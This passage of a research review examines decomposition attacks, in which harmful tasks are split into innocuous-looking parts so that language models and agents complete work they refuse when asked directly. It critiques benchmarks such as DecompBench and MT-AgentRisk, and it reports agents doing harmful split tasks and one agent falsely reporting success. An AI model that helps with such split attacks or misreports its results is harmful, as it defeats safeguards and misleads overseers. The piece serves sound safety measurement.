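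Linder and colleagues would therefore have a model judge the technical content of a request and ignore the user's stated purpose. They propose a way to write refusal rules but don't measure how often models refuse. Most of them work at the AI security company Irregular, whose published summary, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, acknowledges that experts still have to grade the requests by hand.

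Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that an agent cannot decide whether to refuse from the content of a request alone, because the same attack may be a harmless exercise on a practice server and a crime on a hospital's website. They propose that the agent inspect the target first, always refusing to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems and always helping with obvious practice targets. Other cases depend on context, and they concede that these currently make up most security work.

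To test this, they built 29 challenges involving nine kinds of web vulnerability. They ran eight models in the same agent software, five times on each challenge, and automated judges recorded whether the agent refused and whether it had inspected the target first. The challenges came in three forms:

- **Practice server under a real address:** the agent is asked to attack a bare demonstration site that appears under the web address of a real organisation. The site is fake, so refusing is a mistake.
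- **Real website with added flaws:** the agent sees a real site from one of the four protected sectors, to which the researchers have linked vulnerable pages on their own machine. The agent should refuse.
- **Plan for a real website:** the agent only has to gather information about a real site and plan a security test. Under the proposed rules it should still refuse.

The refusal rates were:

| Model | Practice server under a real address | Real website with added flaws | Plan for a real website |
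|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request to attack the fake site and none of the requests to attack the real ones. More than the target changed between these requests, so the table does not isolate the target's effect. The models that complied most often cited statements in the request about permission and scope, which an agent cannot verify. Jones and colleagues regard such statements as a major reason for the low refusal rates. In the competition study, by contrast, claims of permission were associated with more refusals. That study used models from 2024 that answered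 single questions, while this one used newer models acting as agents, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

In 800 runs on real websites with added flaws, the agent inspected the site and then refused, as the researchers wanted, only 18 times. Failure to recognise real sites does not explain this. When the researchers stopped the planning task after the agent's first look at a site and asked what it was, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised a real production site 95% of the time, yet it refused none of those tasks. However, when a request misdescribed the target, no model recognised the real site more than 15% of the time.

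Jones and colleagues summarise six of the eight models as showing near-zero refusal. That holds for the real websites, but five of the six refused at least some requests involving the practice server far more often. The sixth, Nemotron, rarely refused anything. A low refusal rate can also come from a weak agent, and the team attributes most of the failures of Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron to poor general agent skills.

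The test covers only web vulnerabilities, and the researchers note that the most valuable targets are often internal systems that the test cannot reach. They also left out models from companies outside the United States. Each rate for the first two forms comes from 20 challenges, so the 100 runs in which GPT-5.2 refused 62 times are not independent. The study did not test split requests, so it provides only a baseline for measuring how much help splitting recovers.

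Judging the target also does little to stop split requests. An agent that attacks a website can inspect the site, but a question about one piece of code or one error message may not mention a target. In the strict form of the test, where each part is sent in a new session, a model that followed the proposed rules perfectly would often have no basis for refusing.

### One model, one account, one date

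The provider can also change which requests are refused without changing the model, by adjusting its filters or giving vetted customers more access. Linder and colleagues suggest several levels of access, from basic registration to a full identity check, with fewer restrictions at each higher level. They add that a model could give a partial answer that reduces the risk, instead of helping fully or refusing. Partial answers would make refusal rates even harder to compare.

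The recovered share depends on the customer's access level. In the invented example used earlier, it was 47%. Suppose vetted access raised the direct score from 5 to 35, while the split score stayed at 40 and the willing model's at 80. The recovered share would fall to 11%, because refusals would now withhold only 45 tasks and splitting would recover 5 of them. Both figures would be correct, but for customers with different access.

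The model version matters as much. On the real websites with added flaws, GPT-5.1 Codex refused 21% of the time and GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused 62%. Using the older rate as the baseline for a test of the newer model would badly understate how much the newer model refuses. Refusal rates also depend on the kind of task. Brown and colleagues found that models refused few of the cybersecurity questions they tested. A researcher therefore has to measure the direct score on the same tasks, through the same account and at about the same time as the split score.

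Readers cannot always confirm this from the published studies. Zhou and colleagues list the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but they list Claude 3.5 Sonnet only by its general name. Anthropic released two versions of that model in 2024.

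## Experiments with hard security questions

After measuring a model's direct score, the next step is to split the same tasks into parts and give those to the same model. Questions with known answers suit this well because a program can mark them and every model gets the same wording. Two groups published early experiments in 2024. In 2025, a third group tried to correct what it saw as their main weakness, that the guarded models would often have helped even if the requests had not been split.

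### Two experiments from 2024

Most safety tests examine one model at a time. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested what an attacker can do with two. The attacker gives the hard but harmless parts of a task to a capable model with safeguards, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without them. In one version of the experiment, a person divided the task. In the other, the weaker model wrote related harmless tasks for the capable model and used the solutions when it attempted the original task.

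The tasks were to produce code with security flaws, Python scripts for hacking, explicit images and manipulative tweets. The team scored each model alone, which gave the experiment both a direct score and a weak baseline. Together the two models succeeded at much higher rates than either did alone. The results suggested that a capable model can help an attacker without writing anything malicious.

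Brown and colleagues object to the hacking script experiment, in which Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results. They note that capable models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the examples in the paper, and splitting a task recovers nothing if a model will do all of it on request. However, the objection covers only the published examples and names only two models, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that their capable model did much worse alone than in combination. Both findings can hold if the models differ in what they refuse.

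Glukhov and colleagues wanted a finer measure than right or wrong. Their attacker is a small open model, which puts related questions to a guarded model and reads the replies. They record the probability that the small model gives to the correct option of a multiple-choice question before and after this exchange, and call the gain impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

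The logarithm reflects how many times more likely the correct option has become. On its own, it would score a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability gives the first rise a much higher score, about 1.98 compared with 0.02 when using natural logarithms.

The team drew its questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. It kept only questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged, which left 335 on cybersecurity, 283 on chemistry and 126 on biology. Three small models each played the attacker, and four open models served as targets, including one trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Split requests leaked more information than an established automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often.

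The leakage score can be positive even when the attacker has learned nothing useful. Suppose the small model initially gives the correct option a 25% probability on every question, and the replies raise this to 50% on half the questions and lower it to zero on the rest. Its average chance of being right is still 25%, but its average leakage is about 0.17, an eighth of what it would score if it became certain of every correct answer.

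Glukhov and colleagues also count how often an initially wrong answer became right. This count leaves out right answers that became wrong, and a model that picked again at random would correct a quarter of its mistakes. Both measures need a control in which the replies contain nothing useful.

Brown and colleagues object to this experiment too, because capable models answer WMDP's questions when asked outright. The objection is only partly right, since Glukhov and colleagues placed the same two filters in front of every target, and these would have blocked any of the questions in its original form. Splitting therefore recovered help that a safeguard withheld, but a provider without those filters would have given the same help when asked directly. WMDP's questions are also a mild test, since the experts behind the collection did not consider them explicitly dangerous.

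Glukhov and colleagues show theoretically that any defence that limits how much an attacker can infer from a model's answers also limits how much honest users can learn, because the same facts are useful to both.

### Making questions that are hard and refused

Brown and colleagues looked for questions on which splitting could matter, but existing collections did not supply them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could complete more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so an attacker would not need a guarded model for those tasks.

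They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, then kept the few that passed their filters for agreement, refusal and difficulty. The biology set took three rounds. The first produced 3,000 candidates, of which 15 passed. The team then listed ten harmful topics that these 15 did not cover and generated 2,000 candidates on them, of which 26 passed. A final 2,500 candidates added 16, and the team removed seven questions that closely resembled others, leaving 50. The rounds add up to 7,500 candidates, but the main text gives 4,800, so the survival rate was either 0.7% or 1.0%.

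None of the difficult mathematics problems or standard harmful requests were both hard and refused. If attackers' real needs resemble these candidates, splitting requests matters for only a small part of misuse. The experiment can't show whether they do, because nobody knows how GPT-4.1's questions compare with what attackers want to know.

There is some independent evidence that the biology questions are difficult. Brown and colleagues took ten models that seldom refuse and ranked them by general ability in biology. Ranking the models by their scores on the new questions gave a similar order, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. For WMDP's biology questions the correlation was 0.11, so those scores were a poor guide to which model was better at biology. This check did not cover the cybersecurity questions.

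The evidence that models refuse the questions is weaker, because the refusal filter used only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model's low score on direct requests is therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen. OpenAI's o3-mini routinely answered the direct requests, and the improved splitting method did no better on it than the older one (81.2% against 82.0%). GPT-5 is a better test, because it played no part in choosing the questions and still scored only 1.3% when asked directly.

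The answer key is based on agreement between models, which can also inflate the split score. If those models share a mistake, the guarded model probably shares it too, and the false answer it passes on is counted as correct. Outside researchers cannot easily look for such mistakes because the team did not release the full set, fearing that it would spread harmful information.

### How much of the gain is guessing

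Blind guessing on four-option questions averages 25%. Refusals push the direct score below that, so some of the gap between the direct and split scores comes from guessing.

In the biology results, GPT-5 scored 1.3% on direct requests, 45.3% with the established splitting method and 50.6% with the improved one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.0%, 41.6% and 46.0% respectively. The table gives the gain in percentage points over three starting points.

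| Gain of split requests over | GPT-5, established | GPT-5, improved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, established | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 44.0 | 49.3 | 38.6 | 43.0 |
| Blind guessing (25%) | 20.3 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Weak model doing every step | 12.1 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |

The last row measures gains against the control in which Qwen2.5-7B did every step itself. Its best score was 33.2% with the established way of splitting and 32.4% with the improved one. This is the fairest baseline because only the model answering the parts changes. Compared with this control, GPT-5's answers added 12 to 18 points, about a third of the gap over its direct score. The smallest gain in the row, 8.4 points, is about four questions out of 50, which could easily be chance.

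Misuse uplift, which starts from the weak model's score, largely avoids this problem.

Examiners have an old correction for guessing. If an attacker knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then:

share known = (score − 25%) / 75%

For GPT-5, this gives 27% with the established way of splitting and 34% with the improved one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives 22% and 28%.

The correction assumes that the attacker either knows each answer or guesses blindly, but replies can also help partially. If they ruled out two of the four options on every question, the attacker would score 50% without knowing any answer for certain. GPT-5's 50.6% could come from this kind of help, from full answers to a third of the questions and blind guesses on the rest, or from some mixture. The difference matters a lot for a real attacker, because ruling out options helps only if the attacker already has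 a list of possible answers.

Guessing also inflates the recovered share. GPT-5's ceiling is unknown, but Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, answered 73% of these questions directly. If GPT-5's ceiling is between 73% and 100%, its recovered share is between 45% and 69% when measured from its direct score, and between 27% and 53% when measured from the 25% that a refused attacker would get by guessing.

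Brown and colleagues came closer to measuring a proper ceiling in a side experiment that tested Llama 3.1 8B on 126 easier biology questions. The model scored 40% as released and 84% when it received the questions in parts. A copy with its refusals trained away did better than every attack, the best of which reached 87%. The ceiling was therefore above 87%, and splitting seems to have recovered between 73% and 94% of what the refusals withheld. However, refusals in an 8-billion-parameter model withhold little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

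### Whether splitting itself helps

Splitting a problem into steps can improve a model's reasoning even when the model wouldn't have refused the problem. The control with the weak model is evidence against this explanation of the gains, and so is a test in which Brown and colleagues varied the number of parts. Accuracy on the refused biology questions rose with the number of parts when GPT-4.1 answered them, but not when the weak model answered its own parts.

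Splitting also lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, which guarded models answer freely. A weaker model loses some of the original question when dividing it up, and loses more when combining the replies.

This control also shows that when a split score falls short of the ceiling, some of the shortfall comes from splitting itself, not from the safeguards. The loss from splitting may be different on harder questions, so the WMDP result shows the direction of the effect but not its size elsewhere.

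Brown and colleagues gave every attack the same budget of calls, so their data also allow a comparison with multi-turn requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an established multi-turn attack scored 20.7%, worse than random guessing, so the model must have refused many of the questions. Splitting the request across separate sessions scored 46.0%. The improved split requests did better than the multi-turn attack on five of the six models compared. The exception was o3-mini, which rarely refused these questions. This fits the idea that a long conversation gives a cautious model more reasons to refuse, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

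Brown and colleagues call splitting the strongest attack on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. On o3, splitting scored 68.8%, against 56.7% for the next best attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, a jailbreak that works within a single request scored 46.7% and splitting scored 46.0%. That difference is less than one question, so the two were level. Splitting's advantage there would be that it is harder to detect, which a success rate doesn't measure.

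### The cybersecurity questions

The cybersecurity set has only 15 questions. Brown and colleagues report that splitting them gave the attacker a modest misuse uplift, smaller than in biology. They chart the scores without listing the values. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval can span more than 40 points, so even exact values would be little help in estimating how much the true uplift differs between security and biology.

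They attribute the smaller uplift partly to refusals, because all the models they tested refused the cybersecurity questions much less often than the biology ones. The lower refusal rate is plausible, given how many legitimate users ask about attacks and vulnerabilities, but it is also a little surprising, since every question had passed a filter that kept only questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. One model's refusal on one occasion evidently predicts little about how other models treat a security question.

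Fewer refusals raise the direct score and so narrow the gap between direct and split requests. But misuse uplift leaves out the direct score, so the guarded model's refusals of the whole question don't affect it, and a smaller uplift needs another cause. The weak model may already have known more about security than about biology, leaving less to gain. The replies to the smaller requests may have contained less of the answer. Or Qwen2.5-7B, which had to combine the replies, may have been unable to use them.

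The published data cannot separate these causes. A control in which the weak model does every step would show how well it performs alone, and a test with a more capable assembler would show whether the original one was failing to use good replies. Brown and colleagues tried more capable open models as assemblers, but only on the biology questions, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% without help and so had much less room to improve.

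The low refusal rates may also be out of date, because Brown and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra often refused in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, but those tests used agents and software flaws, so they don't give a refusal rate for multiple-choice questions. If current models also refuse these questions more often, the direct score would fall and splitting could recover more. The weak baseline would not change, so misuse uplift would not necessarily rise.

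### From a correct option to a working attack

The multiple-choice format limits what even a large, well-checked set of security questions could show. The published examples are about which tool suits a job or which step comes first. An attacker who picks the right tool still has to obtain it, set it up for a particular target, and deal with whatever goes wrong, and can fail at any of these steps. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the guarded model passed on a fact and that the weak model could use it to choose between options, but it doesn't test whether they could carry out the attack.

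The four options also help the weak model, which has them while it plans its smaller questions. Someone planning a break-in has no such list, and finding the possible answers may be the hardest part of the work. In this respect, multiple-choice tests overstate how much a weak model can recover.

Other features lead to an underestimate. Qwen2.5-7B is a poor stand-in for a criminal with some experience, who could recognise a useful detail in a reply, ask a better follow-up question and test the answer on a real machine. Brown and colleagues describe models without refusals as cheap but imperfect substitutes for people without expertise. The questions also leave out practical work such as debugging, where a guarded model might be most useful.

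The success rates also don't account for the chance that a monitor catches the attacker before he has all the parts, so they overstate what he would achieve against a provider that checks whole accounts. Brown and colleagues tested monitors that look for malicious users, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the monitor each user's most suspicious past requests raised its score from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller trained classifier.

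## Experiments with agents that carry out the task

Experiments with agents test what a model will do for an attacker, in addition to what the attacker could learn from it, which multiple-choice questions test. After the agent stops, researchers check the state of the test environment to see whether the agent completed the task. If the task was to plant a false entry in a log, they check whether the log contains that entry.

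This scoring rules out lucky guesses, but it adds failures unrelated to safety. Agents mistype commands, misread files and run out of time, so a study has to count these failures separately from refusals.

An agent can also refuse at any step, so the refusal rate from a single exchange might poorly predict how often full runs end in refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two rates on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. Across eight models, the rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with full runs giving the higher rate for four models and the lower rate for the other four. This is only a rough check because the two tests used separate set-ups. An error of that size would hardly affect the main experiment below, where splitting the request lowers six of seven models' refusal rates by more than 75 points.

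### How DecompBench works

Kothamasu and colleagues released DecompBench in June 2026 with results for three agents, and an October revision covers seven. They wanted tasks that divide naturally, because harmful requests from older collections may not break into harmless parts.

They first listed 335 neutral actions that the test environment allows, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 seed tasks by hand, each a diagram of steps with arrows showing which steps need the output of others. Software filled in the steps with actions from the list, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected implausible combinations, and GPT-4o wrote a description of each task's goal. This produced 253 tasks in eight categories, which the team checked by hand.

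Each agent attempted every task both as a direct request and as a split one. GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average, and the agent received them one at a time, with its conversation history cleared between parts. Only the environment carried over, so an agent could use a file it had saved during an earlier part but had no record of why it had saved it. GPT-4o also received a description of the environment, including names of files, tables and users, so the setup fits an attack by a dishonest employee better than one by an outsider.

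Each task has its own list of conditions, and an attack succeeds only if all of them are met. Scripts check the environment for concrete changes, such as a new database row, and a language model judges conditions that a fixed rule can't check, such as whether a forged document is convincing. A split task counts as refused if the agent explicitly declines any part.

To check that the parts were harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues ran all 1,522 of them individually through three guard models, which are trained to spot harmful text. The guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless, and a person who reviewed 150 of them agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time. If each task has six parts and the flagged parts are spread at random, a guard would flag at least one part in 15% to 19% of the tasks. Some of those flags will be false alarms, but a provider that filtered every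 request this way might have interrupted some of the attacks.

### What the agents refused and completed

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of direct requests and 5.5% to 16.6% of split ones. With splitting, their full success rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The last column of the table gives the share of split tasks that the agent neither refused nor completed.

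| Agent | Refused, direct | Refused, split | Completed, direct | Completed, split | Broke down, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
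| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight coding model, refused less than a quarter of the direct requests, so splitting had fewer refusals to remove. Its success rate still doubled, and nearly all of its remaining failures were execution errors.

Errors also caused most of the other agents' failures on split tasks. Refusals caused between 12% (GLM-5.3) and 32% (GPT-5.6 Sol). No single cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's errors. For four of the seven agents, the most common cause was misusing a service, such as by sending a malformed command. In one run, an agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value to every later step, and then reported success.

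Kothamasu and colleagues located the first error in each of 198 failed GPT-5-mini runs and found that 57% of these errors occurred in the last third of the parts. By then the agent had done much of the work, so the full success rate understates what an attentive attacker could get. On split tasks, GPT-5-mini met 87.4% of all conditions but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of direct requests and completed none, yet it met 13.7% of the conditions for partial credit. Either it did some of the work before refusing, or the untouched environment already met some of the conditions. Partial scores on split tasks should therefore be compared with the partial score on direct requests, not with zero.

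The team ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder three times each and the other four agents once, possibly because runs take so long. For the June version, a full pass took about 15 hours with direct requests and 36 with split ones, because the tasks share services and must run one after another. The standard deviation of success on split tasks between runs was less than 2 points for the two closed models and 3.8 for Qwen3-Coder. For a single run, the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5's 42.7% is about 37% to 49%, and the true range is probably wider because many tasks are variants of the same seed.

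### How much the planner contributed

Splitting a task can hide its purpose, but it can also make the work easier, since the agent receives a plan that GPT-4o has already worked out. Qwen3-Coder rarely refused, so its results give a rough idea of the second effect. It completed about 21% of the direct requests that it did not refuse and about 33% of the split ones. If it would also have completed 21% of the direct requests it refused, then only about 5 of the 16 percentage points it gained came from removing refusals, and the other 11 came from easier work. This division is approximate because the tasks it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

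Kothamasu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed as the weak baseline. It refused none of the direct requests, but it completed none of them and met about 6% of the conditions, which shows the whole tasks were too hard for it. The team never gave it the split tasks, so nobody knows how many it could complete with GPT-4o's plan. If the baseline is zero, misuse uplift equals the split score, which is 68 points for GPT-5-mini. A fair baseline would give Llama the same split tasks.

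Qwen3-Coder, whose weights are free to download, did attempt the same parts and completed 32.0% of the split tasks. With that as the baseline, the uplift falls to 36 points for GPT-5-mini, 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, completed 53.0%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Judging by these single runs, an attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 would have gained little or nothing by using the strongest closed models instead. The experiment also did not test an attacker who gives the hard parts to a closed model and the rest to a free one.

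The ceiling, which is the score a strong willing model would get on the whole task, is unknown because no such model attempted the tasks. The closed agents scored zero when asked directly, so their recovered share is the split score divided by the ceiling. The ceiling cannot exceed 100%, so the recovered share is at least 68% for GPT-5-mini and 43% for Claude Opus 5. It could exceed 100%, because the agents with split requests had a plan that a willing model given the whole task would lack.

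### Why the strongest closed models scored lower

GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The gaps, 20 and 25 points, are too large to attribute to a single run. The newer models refused more often, which explains about half of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol (11 of 20 points) and a third of it for Claude Opus 5 (8 of 25). The rest comes from breakdowns, which were more common in the stronger models even though more capable models should make fewer mistakes.

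The published results don't explain this. A run cut short by a provider's filter might count as a breakdown, because the study counts a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines. A model might also comply half-heartedly, which would fit two of the causes of breakdown the study lists, content that was not convincing enough and a correct action whose accompanying text gave away its purpose. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and one explanation is unlikely to cover all the breakdowns, since no single cause dominated for any agent.

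The stronger models' extra refusals are easier to interpret because each part was sent in a fresh session. An agent that refused was reacting either to that part alone or to something it found in the environment.

### How much of this is hacking

Audit tampering and financial crime make up 24.5% and 22.1% of the DecompBench tasks, together about 118 tasks, but only 22 of the 101 seeds. Financial crime has nine seeds and about 56 tasks, so each seed plan appears roughly six times in slightly different forms. Data theft has the most seeds, 29, but no more than 33 tasks.

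The categories more relevant to cyber misuse are unauthorised access, data theft, and attacks on code and its suppliers. Kothamasu and colleagues report that no category consistently had the highest or lowest success on split tasks across the seven agents, so there is no sign that the overall result depends mainly on fraud and falsified records. The evidence is thin, however, because each of the six smaller categories has between 15 and 33 tasks, and with 15 tasks a 95% interval can be 45 percentage points wide.

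The tasks also cover only one part of an intrusion. The agent starts inside the organisation's systems, and its catalogue of actions comes from documented functions of the services there. Only six of the 335 actions involve obtaining passwords or other credentials. The tasks resemble what a corrupt employee or an intruder who has already broken in might do. Finding an unknown flaw and writing an exploit for it is a different kind of work, and success at either kind is weak evidence of success at the other.

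### Two related benchmarks

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark built from 365 harmful tasks, most of them from earlier collections. Each task has a direct version and a multi-turn version that spreads it over an average of 3.19 messages in one conversation. Across six models, the share of tasks completed was 16 percentage points higher on average in the multi-turn version. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from about 45% to 72%.

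MT-AgentRisk tests multi-turn requests, but only 30.4% of its tasks divide the harmful work. The other 69.6% disguise the harmful instruction and keep it whole. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73.2% of the disguised tasks and 69.4% of the divided ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The benchmark shows that these models can be led to do harmful work over several messages, but it can't show that dividing the work is the cause.

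*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks, none of which has a split version. The user is malicious in some tasks and innocent in others, where the danger comes from a careless shortcut or from a colleague played by another model. The benchmark can therefore provide scores for direct requests, but it can't measure the effect of splitting them.

Kothamasu and colleagues reran both benchmarks with three of their own agents. They kept only the 99 OpenAgentSafety tasks in which the user is malicious. The table shows these single runs beside the DecompBench results.

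| Agent | Benchmark | Refused, direct | Refused, divided or disguised | Completed, direct | Completed, divided or disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | DecompBench | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| | MT-AgentRisk | 46.0% | 24.4% | 32.6% | 48.5% |
| | OpenAgentSafety | 24.2% | none | 58.6% | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DecompBench | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| | MT-AgentRisk | 54.5% | 19.5% | 31.8% | 44.7% |
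| | OpenAgentSafety | 29.3% | none | 30.3% | none |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | DecompBench | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |
| | MT-AgentRisk | 20.3% | 7.4% | 29.6% | 50.7% |
| | OpenAgentSafety | 11.1% | none | 65.7% | none |

GPT-5-mini gained 68 points from splitting on DecompBench and 16 on MT-AgentRisk. Much of the difference arises because the closed models refused nearly all of DecompBench's direct requests, which state the harmful result openly, while MT-AgentRisk's direct requests already succeeded about a third of the time. Splitting therefore helps an attacker much more when the aims look as blatant as DecompBench's than when they pass for office work.

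The three benchmarks are also less independent than they look. MT-AgentRisk takes at least 140 of its tasks from OpenAgentSafety, and DecompBench draws on OpenAgentSafety for its categories and some of the names in its environment. All three run their agents in OpenHands. A flaw in that software or in the shared tasks could affect every result.

Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, at preparing the multi-turn versions, and report that both were effective. An attacker may therefore not need a closed model for this step, which helps answer the objection that DecompBench used a capable commercial model to do the splitting. They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on a subset of 100 tasks, and the results varied by less than 3 points. Multi-turn success was 88% on that subset but 72% on all 365 tasks, so the choice of tasks mattered far more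 than the randomness between runs.

Li and colleagues also had agents try out their tools in a simulation and write safety notes to use in the tests. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 87.1% of the direct requests, up from 43.6%, and its multi-turn success rate fell from 72% to 22%. It refused none of 170 ordinary tasks, but these tasks, like MOCHA's programming tests, are weak evidence of how it would handle requests from defenders.

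### Who decides whether an attack worked

Inspecting the environment does not remove the grader problem, because some harm leaves no trace that a script can find. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both methods on every run: a script checked the final state, and GPT-4.1 read the record of the agent's actions. For o3-mini, GPT-4.1 found unsafe behaviour in 72.7% of runs and the scripts in 32.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4, both figures were 49.1%. Part of the gap is deliberate, since GPT-4.1 also counts failed attempts. But in 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, GPT-4.1 judged the run safe when a script had found real damage.

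Two people then labelled 100 runs by GPT-4o. They labelled 71.7% unsafe, while GPT-4.1, as the judge, labelled only 35.9% unsafe. GPT-4.1 often mistook an error message for a failed run when the agent had carried on, and it missed cases where the agent went along with a harmful request without saying so. It did much better in MT-AgentRisk, where its verdicts matched people's 93.5% of the time. There it had to decide whether an agent completed, refused or failed a stated task, which is easier than deciding whether the agent's behaviour was safe.

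DecompBench's judge decides even narrower questions, one condition at a time, which should help. But the hardest conditions are subjective, such as whether a forged record is convincing, and an error on one of them changes the verdict on the whole task.

OpenAgentSafety reports unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of tasks, but these rates exclude the 35% to 49% of tasks in which, according to the judge, agents failed before reaching anything dangerous. Over all tasks, the range is about 30% to 41%. Both calculations are valid, but a study that used the first for its direct score and divided by all tasks for its split score would understate the gain from splitting. Computer security tasks had some of the highest unsafe rates, 72% to 86%, though the category includes mistakes such as exposing a private key while setting up a server.

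### When agent software divides the work

A task can be split without anyone intending it, because many agent systems use one model to break a job into pieces and another to carry them out. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested how this affects refusals on 300 desktop tasks. In every task the user's request is innocent and the danger comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks when working alone and in 92.7% when working under a GPT-5 planner in a system called CoAct-1. Both figures count a task as harmful if any of three runs ended in harm.

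To find out why, the team picked 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused at the first step when working alone, but that CoAct-1 had never refused in three runs. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the planner's complete list of pieces in one message, and it carried out the harmful action in 79.1% of the tasks.

The model had refused all 43 tasks, but when the team reran the original requests, it carried out 12 of them (27.9%). The team had chosen tasks that the model refused every time, and a set chosen that way will include some refusals that were partly luck. The rise is therefore from 12 tasks to 34 (79%), not from zero. This rise may still be somewhat too large, because the team also chose tasks that CoAct-1 had failed to refuse.

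In a further test, the model had to work out the user's original request from the list of pieces. When the team used these reconstructed requests as instructions, the harmful rate was 86.1%, so even with every piece in front of it, the model did not recover what had made it refuse. That is discouraging for defences that examine a user's requests together. However, the pieces in this test had lost a warning about the surroundings, whereas an attacker's pieces together lead to a harmful goal, which may be easier to recognise.

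The planner also refused more tasks when it divided the work into larger pieces. On 80 tasks that had gone wrong at least once, Ding and colleagues limited the model doing the work to 2, 5, 10 or 20 actions per piece, keeping the total number of actions the same. The planner refused 5 tasks with the smallest pieces and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in one piece. They think that writing out the full plan exposes the risk. Even then, the planner let 65 tasks through, and the model doing the work refused only one or two tasks at any setting.

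The tasks involve no malicious user, so they don't measure how much refused help an attacker recovers. But systems like CoAct-1 complicate the direct score, because they split a task before passing it to the model that carries it out, even when a researcher sends the task whole. A low refusal rate on direct requests then already includes some of the effect of splitting, so the measured gain from splitting will look too small.

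## How good the recovered answers are

A model may answer badly even when an attacker gets around its refusal, for example by splitting the task or using a jailbreak. When Kothamasu and colleagues gave agents split tasks, execution errors caused more of the failures than refusals did, so a low score doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

The cleanest way to measure how much splitting a request lowers the score is to give a model that refuses nothing the same tasks twice, once whole and once split. Any drop in score then comes from the splitting. Suppose this model solves 80 of 100 tasks when they are whole and 60 when they are split. If an equally capable model with safeguards solves 45 of the split tasks, then splitting accounts for 20 of the 35 lost tasks and the safeguards for the other 15.

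Two studies got around the shortage of strong willing models by using harmless questions, which ordinary models answer freely.

### The jailbreak tax

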